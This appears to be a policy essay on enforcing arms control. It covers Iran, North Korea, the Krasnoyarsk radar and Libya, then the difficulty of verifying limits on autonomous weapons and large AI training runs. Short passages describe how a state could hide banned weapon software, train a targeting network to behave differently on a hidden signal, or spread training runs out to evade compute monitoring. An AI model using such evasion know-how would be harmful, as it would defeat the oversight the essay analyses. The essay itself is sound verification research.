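Najafi also argued on legal grounds that the attacks had destroyed the "legal, technical, and operational foundations" for normal safeguards (quoted by the journalist Liechtenstein, 2026, in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). Iran can point out that the agency's member states had long ago declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, as Grossi reminded the Board on the day of the first strikes.

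The Western governments answer that Iran's duties continue. In June 2026 they said Iran's cooperation fell far short of what the law requires "even considering the extenuating circumstances it faces" (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Grossi agrees that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and has said no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites.

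The Western answer seems right on the law, since a safeguards agreement that lapsed whenever a state came under threat would fail just when other governments most needed it. But it does not address Iran's fear of helping an attacker, and one of the governments giving that answer, the United States, had itself bombed the sites. The United States also co-sponsored the resolutions demanding access to them. Britain, France and Germany said in March 2026 that they had taken no part in the strikes.

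### What force did to verification

Bombing had some advantages over another resolution. Iran had avoided the agency's questions for six years, and air strikes required neither Iran's cooperation nor a Security Council vote. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which reduced what it could gain from its uranium in the near future.

The strikes also deprived the agency of nearly everything it knew about that uranium. They imposed a heavy loss on Iran (L in the formula for the gain from cheating) but lowered the chance of detecting its next violation (p). Governments used to have a verified figure for material close to weapons grade, but now they have an estimate from June 2025 and satellite pictures of tunnel entrances. A small secret enrichment plant would be more dangerous now than before the strikes, because Iran could supply it with uranium that nobody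 is monitoring.

Inspectors lost access partly because of the attacks and partly because of Iran's own decisions. The agency stopped inspecting because of the attacks, but Iran kept the bombed sites closed after the fighting paused in 2025, and it ended the Cairo agreement in response to a vote, not a strike. The strikes also did not legally enforce the Board's finding. The Board had just postponed the referral and endorsed the talks between the United States and Iran. Israel attacked a day later, so nobody can know whether the extra time would have worked.

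Iraq's experience suggests that force might help inspectors when it is threatened, or when it ends in a defeat that lets the Security Council write the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq opened sites several times under threat of attack, and the most intrusive inspections ever carried out followed its military defeat. Air strikes without such terms made inspection harder. The bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to hide his programme better, and Operation Desert Fox in 1998 ended inspections for almost four years. Air strikes on Iran have so far also made inspection harder.

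A threat also works only if cooperation appears to offer safety. Iran was negotiating with the United States when Israel attacked in June 2025. Grossi attended indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the second campaign began two days later. Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that talking would not protect them. Other governments may conclude that accepting inspections would not protect them either, since the bombed plants included some that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited for years.

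In July 2026 the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group that favours negotiated limits, judged that the war had failed to advance nonproliferation. The evidence on inspections supports that view so far, though the final result depends on whether Iran rebuilds.

President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Inspectors would then have to establish a new baseline, which could be difficult even if Iran were entirely honest. Some of the uranium may lie under collapsed buildings, and some may have leaked or dispersed. Iraq had destroyed the evidence along with its weapons, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. In Iran, bombing may have destroyed part of the evidence, so if inspectors recovered less uranium than the old figures showed, that would not by itself show that Iran had hidden the rest.

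## Why governments that know of a violation still do not punish it

A government that prefers not to punish Iran can cite how little inspectors now know. But governments have also been unwilling to impose penalties when the facts were clear, as they were when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither had broken it, but all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on the restraint they wanted from both. Roberts reports that the United States nevertheless found little or no support for economic penalties.

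Better inspections would not have changed that. The obstacles were political, and five of them recur.

| Obstacle | How it prevents a penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A protecting veto | One permanent member blocks binding sanctions | Russia's vetoes over Syria |
| Disagreement among enforcers | They differ on how serious the breach is | Britain and France over Germany in the 1920s |
| Cost to the punisher | The penalty hurts those who impose it | South Korea and Japan, facing North Korean threats in 1994 |
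| Competing goals | Trade or peace talks matter more | Permanent members eager to buy Iraqi oil in the 1990s |
| A violator who cares more | It will bear more than its accusers will inflict | North Korea |

These obstacles overlap. A permanent member usually vetoes sanctions because they would harm its interests or interfere with another goal, and it would still have that reason to oppose them if it lost the veto.

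### North Korea after the referral of April 1993

When the IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April 1993, the breach was hard to dispute because the country had openly refused a special inspection. In May the Council passed Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea and the United States issued a joint statement that included assurances against the use of force. North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

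Over the next year North Korea let inspectors do only part of their work, and in June 1994 it gave notice that it would leave the IAEA as well. American officials disliked all their options. They expected that military action could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, according to Koch and colleagues. Sanctions by the United States alone would have had little effect, because the two countries barely traded. North Korea threatened to answer new sanctions with force, and Washington found few allies willing to support even economic measures. China had made clear it would not accept sanctions.

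The United States negotiated a freeze instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea stopped its plutonium-producing reactors and related plants, and promised to dismantle them once an international consortium had built it two power reactors. It would receive fuel oil in the meantime. It did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, which it had broken in 1993, until the new reactors were largely complete. The consortium never finished either reactor, although by the end of 2005 South Korea had contributed about $1.45 billion, Japan $499 million and the United States $405 million.

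Koch and colleagues object that the 1994 agreement rewarded North Korea for keeping promises it had already made. They are right, but the freeze held at the declared plants for eight years, and it is hard to name a penalty available at the time that would have worked as well. The agreement's vague wording was a more avoidable fault. Goldschmidt notes that it allowed North Korea to refuse some sampling and measurements, and that the country submitted no accounts for the frozen plants.

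The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme and said that a North Korean official had admitted it. The consortium suspended fuel oil shipments, and in December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. The Board again found North Korea in non-compliance on 6 January 2003. Four days later, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already used up all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. Many governments questioned this argument, but China kept the Security Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal.

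That autumn a senior North Korean official said the country had a workable nuclear weapon. The Council still imposed no penalty. The United States imposed some sanctions of its own but put most of its effort into new talks with North Korea, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned arms and luxury goods, froze assets and restricted travel by people linked to the nuclear programme. Goldschmidt calls this the Council's first legally binding action in the case, more than 13 years after the first referral. Koch and colleagues date the first sanctions to July 2006, but the Council passed that resolution in response to a series of missile launches. By either account, the Council imposed sanctions only after a missile or nuclear test, although North Korea had already refused inspectors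 and left the treaty.

Washington soon eased the pressure again to keep the talks going. In March 2007, five months after the test, it agreed to release about $25 million of North Korean money that it had frozen at a bank in Macau in 2005. In June 2008 it accepted a nuclear declaration that left out uranium enrichment. North Korea still refused the inspections the United States considered necessary. It left the talks in April 2009 and tested a second weapon the following month.

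### China's reasons

Goldschmidt thinks North Korea got so far mainly because China opposed effective sanctions until 2017. China said it worried that harsh sanctions could bring down the North Korean government. Hundreds of thousands of refugees might then cross into China, and Korea might reunite under the South, which would give China a border with an American ally that hosts more than 25,000 American troops. Roberts adds that China objects in principle to interference in other countries' affairs, partly because outside powers interfered so often in its own.

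China's trade with North Korea mattered as much as its vote on the Security Council. China accounted for more than 90% of North Korea's trade, so sanctions it did not enforce could do only limited damage. North Korea's rulers could also make ordinary people bear most of that damage. Koch and colleagues contrast this with Iran, which they think accepted the 2015 nuclear deal largely because its society could not tolerate the sanctions.

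North Korea's collapse would have hurt China directly, while the benefit of upholding the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been shared by the whole world. Goldschmidt accepts that China's fears were legitimate but points out that its policy left China with a nuclear-armed neighbour. The policy would be easier to defend if China had used the time it gained to bring North Korea back into compliance.

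The veto is only part of the explanation. In 1994 the United States lacked support from its own allies, and after 2003 it repeatedly chose concessions. A Council without vetoes might have imposed sanctions earlier, but governments would still have had to propose and maintain them.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States got the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk taken down without force, economic sanctions or a vote in any international body. The radar was still under construction when American intelligence discovered it in July 1983. The ABM Treaty on missile defence required it to face outward from the country's edge, but it faced north-east across Siberia.

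Former Soviet officials say that building at Norilsk, a legal site in the far north, would have been very expensive because of the permafrost. They expected Washington to treat the choice of a cheaper site as a technical breach. The US Defense Department suspected a more serious purpose. The treaty banned nationwide missile defences, and a radar this large would be the slowest part of one to prepare because it takes years to build.

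The Soviet Union first claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was unconvincing, because the antenna pointed towards the horizon. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded that the radar "contradicts" the treaty. The Soviet Union did not admit this publicly until almost three years later.

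In the meantime Moscow offered one compromise after another:

- From 1985 it proposed to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain.
- In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported.
- In September 1988 it suggested turning the site into an international space centre.

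The United States rejected all of them and insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar without conditions. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in a letter to President George H. W. Bush. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar a clear violation. Dismantling had only just begun in late May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

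American officials had toured allied capitals to win support. The allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were not persuaded that it was part of a nationwide defence. They had some reason to doubt this. Members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 judged it poorly suited to guiding missile defences, and according to the National Security Archive, visits to other Soviet military sites showed that the Reagan administration had exaggerated Soviet capabilities. The allies' doubts did not affect the outcome, because the ABM Treaty had only two members and Washington did not need its allies' approval.

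#### American persistence or Gorbachev?

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and rank Gorbachev's rise to power second, but their account supports dividing the credit more evenly.

The United States was firm about its demand but much less firm about penalties. In May 1986 President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would no longer observe the limits of earlier missile agreements that the Soviet Union was violating. He also continued existing weapons programmes, but neither step was specific to the radar. In March 1987 his administration called compliance with old agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, then signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that December. The Defense Department wanted to declare the radar a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty. The State Department objected,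 and Reagan never made the declaration.

Washington did keep one useful form of leverage by linking the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which Gorbachev wanted, to the radar. By 1990 it had privately softened this condition to require only an agreed plan and reasonable progress on dismantling. The May 1990 newspaper report described the dismantling as an attempt to clear the way for the treaty.

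This leverage depended on having a Soviet leader who valued better relations and lower military spending. Koch and colleagues doubt that any of Gorbachev's predecessors would have given up the radar for the sake of relations with Washington. Even Gorbachev defended it for more than four years and gave it up only after the United States had refused his offers to concede less. If Washington had accepted one of those offers, he would probably have kept at least the buildings. American persistence and a receptive Soviet leader both seem to have been necessary, although a single case cannot prove it.

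There is less evidence that an American military build-up forced the decision. Iklé had thought that the prospect of one would deter cheating, and the obvious candidate here is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig finds from official Soviet documents that the programme seriously concerned Moscow but was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control negotiations. His article is about the programme rather than the radar, so it bears on Krasnoyarsk only indirectly.

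A change of leadership also makes it easier to admit a violation. Shevardnadze said that Soviet leaders had needed time to learn "the whole truth" about the radar station, and implied that the military had misled them (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Katayev's note makes this hard to believe, and in November 1987 Shevardnadze himself had signed a memorandum on how to negotiate over the radar. But the story let the government admit the violation while blaming someone else. Boris Yeltsin had a similar advantage when he acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992.

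### Libya, 2003 to 2004

Libya settled its case much faster. It had secretly bought nuclear material, centrifuge parts and information on weapon design, but could not yet make a bomb. On 19 December 2003, after months of talks with Britain and the United States, it announced that it was giving up the programme. The three governments began removing the equipment, and IAEA inspectors watched some of it leave for the United States. Libya also gave inspectors more access than its agreements required. The Board referred the case, for information only, less than three months after the announcement. The IAEA took until September 2008 to conclude that no questions about Libya's undeclared activities remained.

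The five obstacles hardly mattered in this case. Libya was negotiating with two governments that agreed on what they wanted, and was giving up a programme that had not yet produced a weapon. Nobody had to organise a new penalty, because the United States could offer to lift its existing sanctions.

*Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr 2019) uses Libya to argue that coercion has serious limits and that voluntary cooperation, checked by existing institutions, works better. Its other main example is South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons around the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa had not been breaking the treaty, so we can learn little about enforcement from its case. Kerr acknowledges that South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under American pressure.

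It is unclear how voluntary Libya's decision was. Libya announced it nine months after the invasion of Iraq, while talking to the two main invading powers. Fear may have contributed, but we cannot tell how much from the timing alone. In 2011, rebels overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, with the help of NATO air strikes, which probably made his bargain less attractive to other governments.

### A comparison of four cases

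In a 2018 study published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia, Koch and colleagues asked the same 12 questions about each of four cases. The questions included what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had accepted the agreement freely, and how the enforcers responded.

| Case | Main enforcers | Most effective pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–1935 | Britain and France | Threat of occupation | Partial compliance, then open rearmament |
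| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1993 | United States | Steady diplomacy at the highest level | Soviet admission and dismantling |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Security Council, led by the United States and Britain | Threat of invasion | Disarmament largely in secret, then war |
| North Korea, 1992–2009 | United States, its negotiating partners and the Security Council | Threat of attack, combined with aid | Temporary freeze, then nuclear tests |

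The study concludes that authoritarian governments and governments forced to sign are more likely to break agreements. It also finds that two-party agreements are easier to enforce than those with many members. Threatening military action may work best against a state that resists compliance. The most important factor may be that the violator cares more about its weapons than the enforcers care about stopping it. Koch and colleagues consider it difficult, and perhaps nearly impossible, to deter a determined violator.

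The lack of compliant states in the study matters most for its claim that authoritarian governments cheat more. Three of the four cases involve dictatorships, but the study also notes that the United States has often been most eager to reach agreements with such governments. Supporting the claim would require knowing how many dictatorships kept their agreements. Koch and colleagues reply that hardly any arms control agreement of the past century escaped violation, but this counts agreements rather than members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and North Korea's breach does not make the treaty a failure for all the others.

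Four cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The conclusion about two-party agreements rests on Krasnoyarsk, where Gorbachev's rise to power could explain the success just as well. The Agreed Framework also had only two parties, and it collapsed. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the study does not cover, also collapsed after Russia deployed the 9M729 missile.

The argument about stakes is plausible, but it can become circular if the only evidence that a government cared more is that it won. The North Korean case avoids this problem because the government had shown what it was willing to sacrifice long before anyone knew the result. Krasnoyarsk is less clear, because the study describes both sides as equally determined for most of the dispute and then attributes the outcome to American determination lasting longer.

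The institute's outlook also affects the study. It doubts that the United States gained much from the ABM Treaty or SALT II, and it cites the strategist Colin Gray's "arms control paradox", the idea that agreements are possible only between states that do not need them. The US Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the work. None of this makes the findings wrong, and some of them are not what one would expect from a sceptical institute. The study calls the 1998 air strikes on Iraq counterproductive and credits the one success it identifies mainly to patient diplomacy.

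### Proposals for more automatic responses

Goldschmidt wants the Security Council to decide on its procedure before the next violation, while no particular state is under suspicion. His standing resolution would work as follows:

1. The IAEA finds a state in non-compliance and asks the Council to act.
2. The Council automatically adopts a resolution on that state. The state must give inspectors wider access, suspend enrichment and other work on nuclear fuel, and accept safeguards on each facility that would survive a withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
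3. If the IAEA's Director General cannot report within 60 days that the state is meeting these demands, the Council meets immediately to adopt sanctions.

The 60-day deadline is meant to stop governments with competing goals from putting off a decision while they try another round of talks. After the finding of April 1993, it would have brought North Korea's case back to the Council for a decision on sanctions by about June. China could still have vetoed them, since the proposal keeps the veto at the last step and does not fix the penalty in advance. Goldschmidt still expects sanctions to become "much more likely". That seems optimistic when a state has a determined protector, although the protector would at least have to block sanctions in public.

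The time limit would also start only after a finding, so governments that wanted more time could postpone the finding, as the IAEA Board did with Iran between 2003 and 2005.

Goldschmidt also proposes that the Council declare in advance that any withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty threatens international peace. Each permanent member would state that it does not intend to veto sanctions on the withdrawing state if it is the only one to object. This pledge would not be legally binding, though it might have put pressure on China in 2003. Two permanent members could still protect a state together, as Russia and China did when they vetoed sanctions on Syria in 2017. Snapback dealt with the veto more effectively, but the Council could use it on Iran only because it had adopted the sanctions years earlier.

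Governments could also agree in advance on how they would respond. This would reduce disagreement among enforcers, who could settle how serious a breach is before they have a particular friend or trading partner to protect. It could also help them share the costs. Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States identify likely violations and choose its responses before it joins a treaty, and that a "red team" of officials start looking for ways to cheat before negotiations begin. But planners will fail to anticipate some violations, as Washington did with the Krasnoyarsk radar, and governments can drop their own conditions, as Reagan did in 1987.

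The Council had adopted neither of Goldschmidt's resolutions by 2018, and it followed no such timetable with Iran in 2025 and 2026. This is most likely because the resolutions would limit the permanent members' freedom to protect allies, trade or negotiations. Other states may also hesitate to attach automatic consequences to withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the treaty allows states to withdraw. France, Germany and the European Union proposed in 2004 and 2005 that safeguards should continue after a state leaves. In 2009 the Council only urged exporters to make this a condition of nuclear sales, in a resolution that was not binding and did not cover plants a state had built itself.

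Agreeing in advance on how to respond to a violation is difficult for a different reason. A government that publicly prepares for cheating may seem to distrust its partner just when it is trying to get a treaty approved, but plans it keeps secret cannot deter anyone.

None of these proposals does much about a violator that cares more about the outcome than its accusers do. Even if sanctions had come faster, the North Korean government was prepared to let its people suffer. Koch and colleagues think that only a credible threat of a major American attack or the loss of Chinese support might have persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. The United States considered such a threat too dangerous, and China feared the consequences of withdrawing its support.

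## What inspectors would have to check under a treaty on AI weapons

No treaty limits AI weapons yet, so there are no violations to find or punish. The closest thing is the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 members that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Members add new rules through protocols, most recently in 2003. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

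### The talks up to November 2026

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts ended three years of work by agreeing on a list of "elements" for a possible instrument. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed negotiations that would produce a draft protocol by 2028, while a group of seven countries wanted one in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October to support moving to negotiations on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine countries abstained.

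The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. Jurist reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, although that includes some that were only open to negotiating. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent. China was less definite. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, according to the United Nations'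 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a deadline for a text, but the governments most likely to own advanced autonomous weapons have not agreed to be bound by the text.

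### Compliance in the draft text

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that experts produced in December, covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also keep a suitable degree of human control, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration of an operation and the number of attacks.

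Under the draft, each state checks itself:

- Before deployment, it should review whether the weapon would be lawful to use.
- It should review later changes that significantly affect how the weapon finds and attacks targets.
- It should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations.
- It must have internal procedures to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war.

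The draft encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It provides for no declarations to other states, no inspectorate and no body that could find a state non-compliant.

Part of this is already law for many countries. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out to the experts that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons. But the article does not require states to publish the results, and some countries, including Türkiye, have not joined the protocol.

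The final version of September 2026 omitted the rule inspectors would most need, on legal reviews of modified weapons. Peru had attached particular importance to keeping these reviews, according to UN Transcripts. After the report's adoption, France listed them among the missing elements, and the United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to conduct them. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France also mentioned "verification measures" among the report's contents, probably meaning checks that states carry out on their own weapons, as in the December draft.

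Before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate insisted that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. Inspectors of autonomous weapons would probably want to see both.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

A small armed drone with a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge could operate in two modes. In one, its software marks a vehicle on the operator's screen and waits for a command to attack. In the other, it attacks any vehicle that matches its target list. The hardware is the same in both modes, and the software may differ by only a few lines of code or a single setting. A technician could load the permitted version before an inspection and the banned version afterwards. Iraq needed trucks to hide its uranium enrichment equipment, and satellites could follow them, but a state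 hiding autonomous software would not have to move any equipment.

The chair of the expert group recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. This helps inspectors, who would not have to prove what a government intended. But it is unclear whether a drone counts as capable if it lacks the necessary software but could receive it by radio in minutes. Counting such drones could bring a large share of ordinary military drones under the definition, while excluding them would mean that an inspector's conclusion may be out of date after the next software update.

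Even with access to the code, inspectors would have to confirm that the weapon runs the code they read. The part that recognises targets is often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values learned from data. Tests can show how the network behaves in the situations tested, but a state could train it to behave differently when it receives a particular signal. An enemy could also use the code to learn how to fool the weapon, which is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

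Many of the limits in the draft also apply to how a weapon is used on a particular mission rather than to the weapon itself. For example, an officer may set the area and number of attacks an hour before launch. An inspector in a depot could check that the weapon has these settings, but not that anyone used them in battle.

### Mittelsteadt's four mechanisms

Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, addresses the narrower question of whether a weapon contains AI and which functions that AI can control. Two of his four mechanisms apply during an inspection, and the other two are meant to keep the result valid afterwards.

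The first is to inspect "verification zones", the subsystems that treaty members designate as ones AI must not control, such as the one that releases a weapon. Inspectors examine the software of those subsystems and the commands that reach them, but not the rest of the weapon. If every command to fire has to come from a human operator, inspectors don't need to assess how advanced the navigation software is.

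A zone inspection would expose less secret code than a full inspection, so a state might accept it more readily. But it would work only if inspectors found every route into the zone. A command that appears to come from an operator could come from a program imitating one, perhaps at a ground station many kilometres away. The inspection also would not show whether an operator who approves each attack has the time and information to judge it.

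Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips in the hardware and trace which subsystems they connect to. Chips are harder to change than code, and a weapon without enough computing power cannot run a large neural network on board. However, the absence of an AI chip is weak evidence of compliance, because ordinary processors can run small networks. Finding one does not prove a breach either, since the same chip can stabilise a video image or help a drone avoid trees.

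To deal with later changes, Mittelsteadt suggests anti-tamper techniques that protect approved code. A simple version uses a cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the string changes. Inspectors record the hash of the approved software and recalculate it on a later visit. If the two hashes match, the software is the same.

A matching hash does not show that the weapon is running the approved software. A state could add a second processor, or program the weapon to report the old hash while it runs new code. Protection built into the hardware would make this harder, but the inspected state keeps the weapon and has years to work on it. Armies also have legitimate reasons to update software often, such as countering enemy jamming. The treaty would have to either require approval for each update or let states change most of the software freely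 and protect only a small part.

Mittelsteadt's last mechanism monitors van Eck radiation, the electromagnetic emissions that electronic equipment gives off. Inspectors would record the emissions of a weapon running approved code and attach a sensor to detect unusual patterns. In principle, this could reveal a change to the code between visits without showing anyone the code. It would probably work better in a quiet hangar than on a battlefield full of radio signals. A one-line change might be hard to detect. The state would also have to accept a foreign sensor on its weapon, which might reveal the weapon's location or something about its design.

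All four mechanisms remain proposals for arms control, although the techniques behind them exist. Companies routinely use hashes and hardware protection to detect altered software, and security researchers study electromagnetic emissions in laboratories. People who use these techniques usually assume that a device's owner wants it protected, but under a treaty the owner may be trying to defeat the protection.

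### Sampling weapons and checking records

Inspectors could not examine every drone in a large army, but they might not need to. If a share f of the stock breaks the rules and inspectors pick n weapons at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the drones carry banned software, inspectors have a 63% chance of detecting it with a sample of 100 and about a 95% chance with a sample of 300. This holds only if they can sample from the whole stock, each check is reliable, and the software is present on the day of the inspection. If the state removes the software before the visit, there is nothing to find, however large the sample. An incomplete declaration would have a similar effect if it omitted the drones that carry the software, because inspectors would sample only from the declared ones.

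*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, 2013) proposes checking how armies use weapons. A state would record what the operator saw and did in each attack, keep the record secret and give a treaty organisation a cryptographic hash of it. If someone later questioned an attack, the state could release the record, and the hash would prove that nobody had edited it since the state submitted the hash.

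Gubrud and Altmann's system of hashed attack records suits a rule about human control better than a depot visit does, and the state would reveal only the few records in dispute. But a hash cannot prove that a record was true when the state made it, or that the state recorded every attack. Other evidence, such as wreckage or intercepted signals, would have to show that an attack took place. The system would also detect a violation only after someone had used the weapon, which is too late for a treaty meant to prevent deployment.

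### Monitoring large-scale training

A different kind of treaty could limit or monitor the training of the most powerful AI models, which the CCW talks do not cover. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. If a treaty limited training compute, the amount of computation used, inspectors could look for these chips.

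Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip achieves 40% of its maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the data centre needs roughly 45 megawatts, as much as a small city.

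A state could make the same run harder to notice by extending it over a full year, which would require only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. Faster chips or more efficient training methods would reduce the number of chips further, so the parties to a treaty would have to revise its thresholds regularly. The state could also split the work among several sites, though the chips would then have to exchange data over longer distances.

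| Tool | What it can show | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | What the computers are doing | In use |
| Electricity records | When a site is running and at what scale | Private generators, and the purpose of the work | Records exist, but no treaty gives access to them |
| Chip sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips a country has bought | Smuggled or secretly made chips | Records exist, but no international register |
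| Security features in chips | Which software a chip is running | Chips whose owner has defeated the feature | Basic versions on sale, treaty versions proposed |
| Sensors and network monitors | Whether chips are working together as they do in training | Chips the state has not declared | Proposed |
| Training records that inspectors can re-run | Whether a declared run matches its description | Runs the state has not declared | Research |
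| Interviews and whistleblowers | Purpose, and sites missing from a declaration | Work known only to a few loyal people | Used in other fields |

The sales records could be particularly useful because inspectors could compare them with the chips a country declares, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth medium. The comparison might be easier for chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. But inspectors would have to start counting early. After 1919, the Allies never had a reliable initial count of Germany's weapons, and many AI chips are already in private hands.

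Inspectors can often find a site from satellite images and electricity records, but these are poor evidence of its purpose, because data centres use similar chips to train models and to answer users' questions. A state can also hide a site's electricity supply from satellites by burying the power lines, as Iraq did at Tarmiya.

#### Looking inside the computation

To learn what chips are doing without copying a company's models, inspectors would need more specialised tools. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a procedure that works roughly like this:

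1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and saved versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run each fingerprint came from.
5. On a computer that both sides trust, inspectors repeat a small part of that run and check that the results match.

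The sampling formula is more useful here than for drones. If a hidden run uses 5% of the chips, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Because the chips keep fingerprints of past work, stopping the run before inspectors arrive would not remove the evidence. The state would have to alter the chips or keep them out of the sample.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to defeat several layers at once, and a government that distrusted another country's chips could still rely on its own sensors.

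This redundancy is the scheme's best feature, but some layers are closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. Treaty members would also have to agree on who makes the monitoring devices, since the maker could build in a hidden way to spy on a rival or switch off its computers.

Declared training runs, the subject of Mark Daley's August 2026 reference case, are easier to check than undeclared ones. A developer that has declared a run can supply records, and inspectors can compare them with the chips, the electricity use and the finished model. Like routine IAEA inspections, this method can miss undeclared sites, a weakness Iraq exploited before 1991. To be confident that a declaration is complete, inspectors would have to rely on chip records, satellites, intelligence and people willing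 to talk.

Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would not enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, because a network that recognises tanks in a video can be small enough to train on a few chips. Compute limits are better suited to systems that need very large general models, such as software that plans military operations. They also do little to control what a state does with a model after training. The state can copy it to other computers or adapt it to a military task with far less computation than the original run required.

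### Two tests for a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) offers a way to compare these cases with older weapons. It compares technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military use from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and military organisations. It does not treat dual use alone as the obstacle, because almost every technology has both civilian and military uses.

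The first test determines how much access inspectors need, and the second how many unrelated secrets that access exposes. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to be hardest when the two uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated. Applied to four cases, the tests give roughly these results:

| Object | Can outsiders tell the military use apart? | Is it built into ordinary industry? | What inspectors would need to see |
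|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, from space | Hardly | Very little, if the treaty only counts silos |
| Biological laboratories | Rarely | Deeply | Equipment, samples, records and staff |
| Armed drones | Often the aircraft, but not its autonomy | Deeply, through cameras, chips and software | Software, control links and records of use |
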